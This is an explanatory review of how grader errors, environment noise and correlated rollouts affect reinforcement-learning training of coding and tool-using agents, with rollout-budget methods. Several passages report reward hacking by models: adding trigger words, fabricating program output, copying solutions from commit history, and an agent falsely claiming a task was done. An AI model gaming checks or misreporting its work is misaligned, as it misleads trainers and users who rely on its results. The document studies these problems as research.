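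The collapse in the last row is surprisingly severe for a grader only slightly worse than chance. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, it wrote longer answers that exceeded the token limit and automatically scored zero, which added false negatives. The problems needed only a single response each, and the flips were independent by design, which makes the noise easiest to average out.

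### Rerunning the tests or rerunning the agent

An error in the grader takes much less compute to correct than one in the environment, because the trainer can rerun the tests on the same patch. Suppose each test run independently gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. A majority vote over three runs is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and distinguishing a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.5 then takes 20 rollouts per strategy instead of 31.

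The extra test runs add little time. In the forking experiments on code repositories, Li and colleagues timed a batch of 64 ordinary rollouts at 78 seconds for running the agent, 9.4 seconds for the tests and 12.7 seconds for the update. Running the tests three times instead of once would add 19% to the total, so needing a third fewer rollouts would save more time than the extra runs add.

When successes are rare, the trainer can rerun the tests only on patches that pass, and accept a patch only if it passes all three runs. This cuts a 10% false-positive rate to 0.1% but raises the false-negative rate from 10% to 27%. When nearly every attempt fails, the reduction in false positives matters more. Telling apart two strategies with success probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 then takes about 3,500 rollouts per strategy instead of about 24,400, and only about one patch in nine needs a second test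 run. Rerunning doesn't help with an incomplete test suite, because it makes the same errors on every run.

Environment noise enters earlier than test noise. If a package server goes down during a rollout, the agent takes a different route and writes a different patch, or none. Retesting that patch doesn't show what would have happened without the failure; only a new rollout, or a restart from before the failure, does. We can measure the two kinds of noise separately by testing one patch several times, then replaying one recorded sequence of actions several times. If results vary more across the replays than across the repeated tests, the extra variation comes from the environment.

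This noise can also affect comparisons based on restored states. Li and colleagues replaced the output of some replayed steps with output from other runs of the same step. With 0%, 5% and 10% of steps replaced, the trained agent solved 36.2%, 35.6% and 34.8% of issues, compared with 33.4% for ordinary GRPO. Each figure comes from one training run, so the trend is plausible but uncertain. Using two alternative branches per decision added 0.4 to 0.6 points with noise and 0.4 without it, so it doesn't seem to address noise specifically.

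When a failure clearly has nothing to do with the agent, the trainer can drop the rollout. Song and colleagues do this when a container (the isolated environment in which the agent works) fails to start or a server error occurs. If 10% of rollouts fail this way and the trainer counts them as failures, telling a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.5 takes 25 rollouts instead of 17. If the trainer drops them, it only has to start about 19 rollouts to get 17 valid ones.

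The dropped rollout also has to stay out of the group average. Song and colleagues use groups of four and compare each rollout with the mean of the other three. If one container fails and the other three rollouts succeed, scoring the failed one as zero would give each success an advantage of +0.33, even though all the valid rollouts had the same outcome. Their procedure excludes such rollouts from both the reward calculation and the update.

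An agent can't have caused a container to fail at startup, before it has done anything, but it may have caused a later crash. Suppose a strategy succeeds in 60% of rollouts and crashes in another 30% because it runs out of memory. If the trainer drops the crashed rollouts, the recorded success rate rises to 86%, and training favours a strategy that often runs out of memory.

### Randomness that the agent should learn to handle

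Some failures belong in the training data because the agent will meet them in use. In the data-file example, downloading succeeds 40% of the time and rebuilding 60%. If the trainer treated server outages as infrastructure faults and dropped the rollouts where the server was down, downloading would appear to work 80% of the time, and training would teach the agent the less reliable strategy. But if the server goes down only because the trainer sends it a thousand requests at once, dropping those rollouts is correct.

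Li and colleagues removed much of this randomness by fixing the version of every package and replaying recorded responses to web requests. This makes branches easier to compare, but an agent trained in such an environment gets little practice with failed installations or changed web pages.

Useful precautions are also hard to learn when failures are rare. Suppose an outage hits 5% of rollouts, and the agent fails in those rollouts unless it has a fallback, which restores its usual 80% chance of success. The success rates are then 80% with the fallback and 76% without, and telling them apart takes about 1,680 rollouts of each. If the trainer caused an outage in half the rollouts, the rates would be 80% and 40%, and about 20 of each would be enough. The trainer would then have to correct for the higher outage rate, or the agent could learn precautions that do more harm than good at the real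 rate.

### How often a second grading differs

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured grader noise in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* by rerunning 1,929 archived evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine. In that system, a coding agent modifies its own code and uses benchmark scores to compare the resulting versions. Each evaluation tested the patch that one agent version wrote for one SWE-bench Verified task. They reran the tests on each patch six times, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. The 11,574 runs took an average of 21 seconds each.

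They later repeated the runs on a second machine, and again with rebuilt container images, which are frozen copies of the operating system, libraries and repository that the tests run in. Every row of the table except the first compares the majority verdicts of three runs.

| Comparison | Evaluations that differed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three runs under the same conditions | 2 | 0.10% |
| Four processors and a quarter of one | 2 | 0.10% |
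| Archived verdict and new verdict | 23 | 1.19% |
| First and second machine | 10 | 0.52% |
| Original and rebuilt images | 16 | 0.83% |

The first row is closest to the random errors in the formula, and errors at that rate have a negligible effect. Even if we treated the 1.19% as random errors in both directions, distinguishing 0.9 from 0.5 would take only 18 rollouts instead of 17.

Most of the other differences were consistent from run to run. All 23 disagreements with the archive appeared in all six reruns. Seven followed a change to the list of required tests, and nine came from tests that fetch a web page, which was unreachable during the reruns. The remaining seven, all on one Django task, passed in all 42 runs on the first machine and failed in all 42 on the second. With the rebuilt images, eight evaluations on the Astropy library went from always failing to always passing. The two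 sets of images had different versions of the test runner, but Ding and colleagues didn't establish that this was the cause. Rerunning a patch on the same machine and image would not have exposed any of these differences.

None of the comparisons changed which agent version was best or how the three variants of the system ranked, but the margins were wide. The best version solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change to produce a tie. In a training group where only one of eight rollouts succeeds, however, a single wrong verdict on that rollout removes the group's entire signal.

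### Larger task sets and live websites

These low rates may not carry over to the large task sets used for training. The re-executed evaluations cover 200 tasks from three well-known repositories, and 73% of them are from Django. Both unstable evaluations came from a single task, but the data are compatible with up to 2.35% of tasks being unstable. SWE-rebench, an automatically collected set, has 6,542 tasks from 1,429 repositories in the version Song and colleagues used, which is too many for anyone to check each environment as closely as in a small benchmark.

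Li and colleagues ran the reference solution of each candidate task three times and kept the task only if the outcomes were identical. This removed 6.8% of tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set of 2,438 tasks, and 9.4% of those from SWE-rebench. The re-execution study found one unstable task in 200. Part of the gap arises because Li and colleagues changed the random seeds and shuffled the test order to provoke failures. In SWE-Gym, the usual causes were tests that relied on the order of items in a set, on randomised hash values or on the local time zone.

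Three runs reliably catch only the flakiest test suites. If a suite fails 10% of the time on a correct patch, all three runs give the same result 73% of the time and the task stays in. The filter also tests only the reference solution, so it can't detect a patch whose code behaves differently from run to run. Ding and colleagues mention another training pipeline that retries a failed reference solution up to ten times. If a single pass is enough to admit the task, the retries have the opposite effect to Li and colleagues' filter, since a suite that fails half the time would almost certainly get in.

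Ding and colleagues also reran patches from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and found larger discrepancies. Of 112 patches that the official evaluation had rejected, 9 passed every one of their runs, as did 3 of 63 in a follow-up. They didn't determine why. In the follow-up, 2 of 146 accepted patches each failed one run in nine because of an intermittent crash in the program under test. The same crash occurred in one run of a reference solution, so even a correct patch on a published benchmark can fail at random.

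Replaying finished patches also leaves out the faults that occur while agents work. The 11,574 original reruns used at most 24 containers at once, and none exceeded its time or memory limit. Song and colleagues had to distribute about 13,000 container images over several machines, and they attribute occasional container start-up failures to faulty hardware or storage.

Live websites change in ways that experimenters don't control. Ding and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of agent benchmarks which found that website changes had broken some of the automatic checks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks. A broken check gives the same wrong result until someone repairs it, so rerunning it doesn't help. Website changes can also alter how often a strategy succeeds. If a shop moves its search box, rollouts from before the move become weaker evidence about how well an agent's usual route works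 now.

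## Failures shared by all the rollouts of a task

Some errors affect many rollouts of a task together. An outage can cause every rollout running at the time to fail, and a test suite that requires a particular function name rejects every patch that uses another. Adding rollouts doesn't average out these errors, because they affect the extra rollouts too. The harm depends on whether the errors affect all strategies equally and whether they recur the next time the policy attempts the task.

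### What a correlated rollout is worth

Suppose the outcomes of $G$ rollouts each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{G}\,\bigl[1+(G-1)\,r\bigr].$$

With independent rollouts, it would be $\sigma^2/G$. The correlated rollouts therefore estimate the success rate only as precisely as a smaller number of independent ones, the *effective sample size*:

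$$G_{\text{eff}}=\frac{G}{1+(G-1)\,r}.$$

With a correlation of $r = 0.1$ between rollouts, 16 rollouts count as $16/2.5 = 6.4$ independent ones. Doubling the group to 32 raises this only to 7.8, and adding more can never raise it above $1/r = 10$, because averaging doesn't remove the luck that the rollouts share.

Rollouts are correlated in this sense when something changes between groups but not within them, such as the state of a server on a given day. A hard task doesn't by itself make them correlated, because if the policy, task and environment are fixed, separately sampled rollouts are independent even when 99% of them fail.

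This makes measured correlations hard to interpret. In *Measure First, Then Allocate*, Tran, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using agents with groups of five rollouts and fitted a within-group correlation of about 0.78. At that value, five rollouts would give as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and a task with a 50% success rate would produce a group with both successes and failures 23% of the time, compared with 94% if the rollouts were independent. But they fitted the correlation to forecast outcomes from records of earlier runs, which included models of other sizes. If earlier models solved a task half the time and the current model nearly always solves it, its rollouts will look correlated relative to the forecast even if they are independent. So 0.78 probably overstates how much luck the rollouts shared.

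### Comparisons within a group

The effective sample size applies to estimating a success rate. GRPO compares rollouts with each other, and a shared disturbance can cancel out of that comparison. With $n$ rollouts of each of two strategies and the same correlation between every pair, the difference between their observed success rates has variance

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n}.$$

For a given $\sigma^2$, correlation therefore makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a slow server lowers the success probabilities of two strategies for a day, one from 0.9 to 0.7 and the other from 0.5 to 0.3. Running more rollouts that day won't correct the 20-point underestimate of each strategy, but the gap between them is still 40 points.

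The cancellation is exact only if the disturbance shifts both probabilities equally. If it halves them to 0.45 and 0.25, the gap also halves. If it affects only the strategy that uses the server, it can reverse the ranking.

### Outages, redrawn errors and persistent errors

An outage that fails every rollout in a group produces identical returns, so the rewards contribute no update. It wastes compute but doesn't reinforce anything. (An outage that starts partway through is worse, because rollouts that finished early get credit for whatever they did.)

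A permanent fault can be equally harmless if it affects all rollouts in the same way. Among 1,127 training tasks, Tran and colleagues found 66 whose checker passed the unchanged starting state, so an agent could succeed by doing nothing. They excluded these and 38 tasks that seemed impossible. In the historical data, none of the excluded tasks had produced a group of rollouts that was useful for training.

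Other shared errors change each time the policy returns to the task. In the data-file example, rebuilding succeeds 60% of the time and downloading 40%, because the server is up only half the time. Suppose all the rollouts in a group find the server in the same state. When it is up, downloading works 80% of the time, and a group with 32 rollouts of each strategy will rank downloading first about 96% of the time. A larger group would make this wrong ranking more likely. To find that rebuilding is better, the policy has to return on other days, when the server may be down. Errors of this kind average out over visits to the task, or over tasks that use the same strategy, regardless of group size.

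Running more rollouts doesn't remove a grading error that consistently favors one strategy. Suppose one strategy fixes a bug and passes the tests 60% of the time, while another never fixes it but passes the tests 90% of the time. The useless strategy has the better test record about 93% of the time with eight rollouts of each, and 99.8% of the time with 32 of each. It would look reliable however many rollouts were run, because they correctly measure how often it passes the tests.

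*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grading errors in reinforcement learning, calls an error systematic if some feature of the response, such as a particular word or layout, causes it. The policy can exploit a systematic false positive if it produces that feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that persistent false positives also limit what an agent can gain by retrying until the tests pass. More retries make it more likely that some patch passes, but not that a passing patch is correct.

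### Whole-group errors that change between visits

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared separate and shared errors directly. They trained language models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, using groups of 16 rollouts. The reward was the fraction of tests passed. They flipped test results at a chosen rate, and each random draw applied to one of four things: a single test result, all the results of one rollout, one test for the whole group, or every result in the group. They drew again each time a problem came up.

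The effect of flipping a whole group is easy to work out. Each return $r_i$ becomes $1-r_i$, which reverses its distance from the group mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If this happens with probability $p$, the advantage is $A_i$ with probability $1-p$ and $-A_i$ with probability $p$, so on average it is

$$(1-p)A_i - pA_i=(1-2p)A_i.$$

The average update keeps its direction as long as $p$ is below one half, but any single update is reversed with probability $p$, whether the group has two rollouts or 500.

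The table gives the final scores on 90 other problems, graded without noise, after training with 10% of results flipped.

| What one random draw flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results of one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test result | 0.852 | 0.864 |

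Errors shared by the whole group did less damage than errors that affected each rollout separately. One likely reason is that flipping every result in a group of failures turns them all into successes, which still leaves no contrast to learn from. If each of the 16 rollouts instead has its own 10% chance of being flipped, 81% of groups in which every rollout failed will contain at least one false success. Most of the noisy settings in the table had only one or two training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

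Plesner and colleagues studied whole-group flips in more detail, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each noise level. Averaged over two evaluations late in training, scores stayed within one percentage point of the clean score of 0.890 through 20% noise and fell 2 points at 30%. The confidence intervals are wide, though. At 20% noise, the interval runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 90 test problems. The best score in each run averaged about 8 points lower than with clean training at 40% noise, and 30 points lower at 50%.

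(At 50%, the flips should cancel on average, but the model still improved from 0.49 to a best score of 0.60. A fixed penalty for leaving out the code block was never flipped, so the model could still learn the format.)

The policy also had many chances to correct a reversed update. Judging by the batch size, each problem had come up about 33 times by the last of these evaluations. The software-repair agent in Pu and colleagues' study made only about three passes over its tasks. With three visits and 20% noise, about 10% of tasks would have more reversed updates than correct ones, though the errors would still average out for strategies shared across tasks.

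Shared errors can also erase updates instead of reversing them. In another experiment, one draw could turn every pass in a group into a failure, and a separate draw could turn every failure into a pass. If only one happened, every rollout got the same return and the group produced no update. With a 10% chance of each, the update survives 81% of the time, disappears 18% of the time and is reversed 1% of the time. The average update is the same as when all of a group's results are flipped together 10% of the time, but its variance is half as large.

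Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots in a grader. They also trained Qwen3 8B using language models as graders, which comes closer to modeling them. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the final score was 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 while the scores given by the grader kept rising. We would expect this if the policy had learned to produce wrong code that the grader accepts, but they did only one training run with each grader and didn't identify a specific exploit.

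### What persistent errors do to training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with four rollouts per problem, and modified a perfect grader so that it made persistent, predictable mistakes.

Random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. The same was true when the grader rejected correct answers containing a certain formatting symbol. The models learned to avoid the symbol and then improved normally.

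False positives were worse. When the grader accepted answers that were only close to correct, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned a reward, so the rewards gave the models little to learn from, and accuracy stalled. Accuracy also stalled when the grader accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", because the models added the word to otherwise normal solutions. When the word was "python", the models wrote Python-like code and made up its output, and accuracy fell to near zero.

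The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the grader accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In one comparison, an error pattern caused a collapse, while a symmetric version with a higher error rate caused only a plateau. Meeting Rad and colleagues' threshold for random errors doesn't prevent such a collapse, because the threshold assumes fixed error rates. Here the policy raises the false-positive rate by learning what triggers false positives.

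These experiments used single-response arithmetic problems with planted errors that were easy to trigger. They show that a persistent error can ruin training, but not how often this happens with real coding agents.

### Persistent errors in real graders

For example, graders that run without network access need a stored copy of every package a patch uses, but some store only the packages the reference solution uses. Besides rerunning archived evaluations, Ding and colleagues tested a reconstruction of a cache of this kind on 11 SWE-bench Pro tasks, chosen because their reference solutions change the project's dependencies. The reference solutions passed on all 11.

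Ding and colleagues then tried 15 other patches that the official evaluation had accepted, covering seven of these tasks. Six failed all three runs with the cache, then passed every run once the researchers added the missing packages. On one task, patches from three models failed because each used a library version that the reference solution didn't.

The 15 tasks were chosen to expose the problem, so six in 15 isn't an estimate of how common it is. In the main sample, turning off the network without replacing the cache rejected none of the 59 patches it could have affected. But an agent trained with the restricted cache would find that adding a different package version always fails on such tasks, and could learn to avoid doing so. The usual check, that the reference passes and an empty patch fails, would miss this error.

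Two audits by OpenAI suggest that many of the tasks agents often fail have tests that reject correct solutions. In one of them, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed the 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of these tasks (59.4%).

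In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task in the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch fails if it doesn't define a function with that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that weren't in the description. One task in the mathematics library SymPy describes one problem, but its tests cover three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed on the other two. When every rollout of a task fails, even 64 rollouts can't show whether the task is too hard for the agent or its tests reject correct work.

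Such tests can reward a strategy other than the intended one. The tests for one Django task use a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 solved the task after recalling from Django's release notes that a later version had introduced the parameter. If a trainer used tasks like this, remembering the original change would look more reliable than working from the description. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models took a more direct shortcut on SWE-bench Pro by copying solutions from a project's commit history.

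OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. An automated review with a final human check classed 27.4% of the 731 as broken, and a separate review by engineers classed 34.1% as broken. Neither review would have caught broken tasks that the filter missed. The faults included tests that accept incomplete fixes and tests that reject correct ones. Training sets built automatically from the same kind of project history presumably have similar faults.

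Lenient graders cause the opposite problem. In *GEPA-Curator*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied GEPA, in which a language model reads an agent's failed runs and rewrites the agent's prompt but not its weights. When tasks didn't specify their target, the rewritten prompt told the agent to do something plausible instead of asking for clarification. On one task, the agent was supposed to clone a code repository but only found the command for doing so. It claimed to have finished, and the grader accepted the claim because the agent had no terminal.

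In the same study, GEPA solved nearly all of a set of 16 learnable tasks when it trained on them together with easy ones. It solved at most 12 when the other tasks were impossible or had inconsistent grading. After failures on two impossible tasks, for example, it added an instruction to the prompt to search more exhaustively. The agent had found one document in five actions with the old prompt, but with the new one it used all 30 of its actions without reaching it. GEPA kept the change because the average score on the batch had still gone up.

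### Blind spots of the model

All the rollouts in a group come from the same policy, so they can all make the same mistake even if they are statistically independent. If a policy misreads a requirement in 95% of its rollouts, 44% of groups of 16 contain no rollout that reads it correctly. If it misreads the requirement in 99.9% of rollouts, that rises to 98% of groups. The rollouts in such a group can only be used to compare different ways of carrying out the wrong instructions.

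Rollouts that look different may still share a mistake. On 100 household tasks, Zhai and Wang measured how far the rollouts in a group diverged over their first steps. Groups that diverged less tended to have less varied outcomes, with a peak correlation of 0.42 in groups of eight and 0.37 in groups of 16. They attribute the lower figure to groups of 16 in which the first actions differed slightly but all the rollouts ended the same way. These groups include ones where every rollout succeeded, so the correlation doesn't measure shared mistakes alone.

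The mistake is harder to find if the grader makes it too. If an agent doesn't account for time zones and a grader built on the same model doesn't either, every rollout in the group passes and the results don't reveal the error.

### What helps when more rollouts don't

Varying the environment can turn a persistent error into one that changes between visits to a task. For example, a trainer can run the same task with different package versions, dates or machines, so that a strategy that depends on one setup sometimes fails.

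Using more tasks helps for the same reason, if each has its own faults. With a correlation of 0.1 between rollouts of the same task and none between rollouts of different tasks, 64 rollouts count as about 26 independent ones when split evenly over four tasks, and about 49 when split evenly over 16. Adding tasks doesn't help with a fault that all the tasks share, such as tests written around a reference solution.

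A second grader helps if it makes different mistakes. The formula for effective sample size applies here too, so averaging the scores of three equally noisy graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is only as good as averaging the scores of 1.5 independent ones. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the label engineers chose most often was that the tests checked too little, while the automated review gave that label to 4.1%. The engineers may have been stricter, but a different kind of reviewer can evidently find faults that the first one misses.

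Held-out tests, which the trainer never uses for rewards, can show whether a strategy works or only passes the tests it was trained on. If a strategy's patches pass the training tests 90% of the time and the held-out tests 50% of the time, about 20 patches are usually enough to show the difference. The held-out tests need to come from a different source than the training tests, since tests written around the same reference solution may reject the same correct patches.

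A trainer can also check the grader before running rollouts on a task. Grading the unchanged starting state reveals tasks an agent can pass without doing any work, and grading several correct solutions that differ from the reference reveals tests that are too strict.

During training, reading the transcripts can help separate faulty grading from real difficulty. GEPA-Curator adds a language model that reads the records of earlier attempts and skips tasks that seem impossible or badly graded. On GitLab tasks graded by a language model, this raised the success rate from GEPA's 82.8% to 84.2%, while a rule based only on recent successes and failures gave 81.8%. On AppWorld, where unit tests check the result, the rule did about as well (48.6%) as reading the transcripts (46.9%). Yu and colleagues explain that inconsistently graded tasks look like hard but learnable ones if we only count successes.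 But the GitLab differences are small, and these scores come from the same tasks used to choose the final prompts.

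## Choosing and spending a rollout budget

Skipping a badly graded task also saves rollouts, which usually take most of the time and compute in agent training. A trainer with a fixed budget has to decide how many tasks to include, how many times to attempt each one, and whether some should get more attempts.

### Budgets in recent training runs

*SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent with eight rollouts on each of 64 tasks per update. The table compares these settings with those of three other agent-training runs.

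| Agent | Tasks per update | Rollouts per task | Rollouts per update | Turns per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (Cao and colleagues) | 64 | 8 | 512 | average 18, rising to 25; limit 50 |
| Software repair (Song and colleagues) | 32 | 4 | 128 | limit 150 |
| Simulated apps (Pu and colleagues) | 90 | 32 | 2,880 | average 42.5 |
| Small games (RAGEN) | 8 | 16 | 128 | at most 5 |

Cao and colleagues also trained three smaller agents, all with eight rollouts per task. They used 64 tasks per update for web research, 32 for an agent that manages its own memory, and 8 for computer use. They show training curves for these three but don't give the number of updates. All of these runs used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what rollout budgets the largest developers use.

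The number of updates matters as much as the group size. Cao and colleagues trained their coding agent for 125 updates, or 64,000 rollouts. The run covered about 4,500 tasks, so each task got roughly 14 rollouts on average. If the policy split those evenly between two strategies, they would be enough to rank success rates of 90% and 50% correctly nine times in ten, but slightly too few for 80% and 50%. The simulated-apps agent had 2,880.

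These totals include rollouts that reached the turn limit or ran out of context. Cao and colleagues left those rollouts' actions out of the policy update but still counted their returns in the group average. They wanted to avoid teaching the agent to prefer short attempts.

### What a long rollout costs

*ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a rollout into three stages that need different resources. Preparing the container depends mainly on disks and networks, and running the agent depends mainly on the speed of the language model. Grading can take a few milliseconds, or several minutes if it involves a full test suite. A typical rollout includes dozens of tool calls, and the agent has to wait for each one. With hundreds of containers running at once, these waits can take longer than the model's computation.

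If the software runs the stages of a rollout one after another, GPUs sit idle while containers start and tests run. Cao and colleagues overlapped the stages of different rollouts, which kept the GPUs about 90% busy and generated rollouts 1.55 times as fast. Their run took 4,601 H100 GPU-hours, or about 4.3 GPU-minutes per rollout, including the updates. An earlier agent, DeepSWE, took 9,180 hours with the same training tasks and scored 36.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 39.4% for their agent using the same simple set of tools.

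Part of this saving came from a better code-search tool. When the agent had only a shell, as many as 50 of the 64 tasks in a batch went unsolved. With the search tool, the agent succeeded more often, so more groups were usable at the same group size.

By the same calculation, the simulated-apps agent used about 37 GPU-seconds per rollout, and the ordinary GRPO run in the forking experiments used about 28. Both used 14-billion-parameter models. However, GPU time can leave out long waits. Song and colleagues stop a rollout after 90 minutes, and the repository-building rollouts in *QWENGYRE* took 1.93 hours on average. At that average, 8,000 rollouts would take 15,440 hours if run one after another, or about 31 hours with 500 running at all times.

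Saving on infrastructure can also damage the data. Cao and colleagues' web-research agent used a second language model to summarise long pages. A training iteration took about 2,100 seconds with that model on a single GPU, and 592 with a commercial service. When the summariser fell behind, requests timed out and rollouts failed for reasons unrelated to the agent. Rewards dipped around iteration 30 and took several more iterations to recover.

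### Choosing tasks before training

The simplest way to save rollouts is to remove unsuitable tasks before training starts. Song and colleagues had two strong models attempt each software issue between 3 and 12 times, and kept only the issues with mixed results. Most issues were always solved or never solved. *ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) generated tasks that require long chains of tool calls, and kept those that another model solved at least once in eight attempts.

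These filters make mistakes, because they too rely on a few rollouts. A task that a model solves 5% of the time has only a 34% chance of passing the eight-attempt test. Cao and colleagues sorted research questions by success in four attempts and labelled those with none "Impossible", but a question that the model answers half the time would get that label one time in 16. (They didn't discard these questions. A quarter of the final training set came from this group.)

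A filter applied once also goes out of date. After 50 updates, the policy may always solve a task that had mixed outcomes at the start, and a task that looked impossible may have become solvable. Adaptive methods therefore keep estimating which tasks are worth more rollouts as the policy changes.

### A pilot stage

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, run a small pilot on many tasks and then spend the rest of the budget on the most useful ones. Their method, Pilot-Commit, works as follows when each training task is to have 64 rollouts:

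1. Draw 384 tasks, three times as many as the update will use, and run 16 rollouts of each.
2. Keep the tasks with 2 to 12 successes. Put harder ones off until a later pass, skip easier ones, and permanently remove any task on which all 16 rollouts succeeded.
3. Run 48 more rollouts on each of 128 kept tasks and train on all 64. Store any surplus tasks for the next few updates.

An update then takes 12,288 rollouts. Ordinary GRPO would take 8,192. Dynamic sampling would take 24,576 because it runs all 64 rollouts on every task before discarding the uniform groups. To save time, Pilot-Commit runs the pilot for the next update alongside the main rollouts for the current one.

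The reason for preferring mixed tasks comes from the size of the GRPO update. Let $\hat p$ be the share of the group that succeeded, and $g^+$ and $g^-$ the average gradients of the successes and the failures. Dividing the earlier formula for a group's update by the group size gives an update of size

$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;\lVert g^+-g^-\rVert.$$

The first factor is largest when half the rollouts succeed. The limits in step 2 favour hard tasks over easy ones because training usually makes tasks easier, so a hard task is likely to become more useful.

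On mathematics problems with 64 or 128 rollouts each, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many rollouts as Pilot-Commit to reach the target accuracy, across models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For the largest model, the reported step times imply about 15 hours of training with Pilot-Commit and 34 with GRPO. With 16 rollouts per problem, GRPO needed only 1.0 to 1.4 times as many, because at that size the pilot used half of each problem's rollouts.

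All of these tests used single-turn math problems, and agent runs often have only four or eight rollouts per task. A pilot of four rollouts would often miss tasks the agent can sometimes solve. At a 12.5% success rate, all four fail 59% of the time. The savings would therefore probably be small unless the trainer also used larger groups.

Pilot-Commit happens to guard against some lucky successes. With a pilot of 16 rollouts, a task with only one success doesn't reach the update, but this also delays learning from the rare success of an excellent new strategy. With a pilot of eight, one success is enough to keep the task in.

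### Predicting the variance

A trainer can predict each task's success rate from earlier results instead of running a pilot. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called VIP. VIP converts each task's text into a vector and assumes that tasks with similar vectors have similar success rates, so new results for one task also update the predictions for similar tasks.

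VIP then divides a fixed number of rollouts so that the total variance of the update is as small as possible. With a baseline that compares each rollout with the average of the others, a task with success rate $p$ and $n$ rollouts contributes variance proportional to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}.$$

The best choice is to make $n-1$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, within upper and lower limits on $n$. If 18 rollouts are split between a task with a predicted success rate of 50% and one with 5%, the first gets about 12 and the second about 6. This is the Neyman allocation used earlier for choosing states to restart from, applied to whole tasks.

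VIP and Pilot-Commit both favour tasks with mixed outcomes. Pilot-Commit does so because these tasks produce large updates. VIP gives them more rollouts because their updates are the noisiest, and averaging over more rollouts reduces the noise.

With an average of eight rollouts per problem, VIP raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 3.4% to 9.7%. The gains were less consistent elsewhere, and with another version of the baseline, VIP lowered the same model's accuracy on the 2025 problems from 7.6% to 6.1%. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a retrieval tool. Exact-match accuracy rose from 20% to 23.2% on one benchmark and from 6% to 10.5% on another. Answering questions with a tool is closer to agent training than mathematics is, but it is still far from a software task with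 50 turns. The predictions and allocation added only about 1% to the training time.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups problems by how often recent attempts solved them, then moves rollouts towards the groups with the noisiest updates while keeping the average number per problem fixed. On mathematics, the method raised pass@8 by a relative 9% to 11% on three model sizes. Since pass@8 requires only one success in eight attempts, this result doesn't show that the models became more reliable.

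### Planning one rollout at a time

AdaRoll-GRPO, the method in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, selects the next question to attempt after each rollout. It initially treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each question. After $s$ successes in $m$ attempts, it estimates the rate as $(s+1)/(m+2)$. Before training, a planning program works backwards from the end of the budget to find which question to try in each possible situation, and stores the answers in a table.

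The plan depends on how the final result is scored. The main version maximises the lowest reward variance of any question in the batch. That value stays at zero until every question has at least one success and one failure, so this objective strongly favours spending rollouts on questions that still lack one of the two.

AdaRoll-GRPO raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 42.6% to 48.6% with an average of eight rollouts per question. It improved the final score in all 42 comparisons across four models, four datasets and three variants of GRPO, by between 0.15 and 11.2 percentage points. The researchers chose the main version partly by its scores on the same test sets, which may exaggerate its advantage, although most of the alternatives also beat ordinary GRPO. All the tests were on single-turn reasoning. Exact planning also suits only small batches,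 because the size of the table grows exponentially with the number of questions.

Records of individual batches show that this objective gave well over eight rollouts to many questions that the model had answered correctly every time, and fewer to questions with mixed results. Pilot-Commit would have skipped those solved questions.

Sampling more rollouts to find the missing outcome has two opposing effects on how lucky actions are rewarded. If 31 of 32 rollouts fail, the lone success gets an advantage of +5.57, about twice what it would get in a group of eight. But a useless action that appears in only one rollout is less likely to be rewarded, because it would appear in the lone success one time in 32 instead of one in eight.

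### Stopping a group early

A trainer can also save compute on agent tasks by stopping some rollouts early. Zhai and Wang's Selective Rollout method uses the first few steps to predict whether a group will have mixed outcomes, so the trainer can stop groups that probably won't. Stopping eight two-hour rollouts after the first quarter, for example, would save 12 hours of container time.

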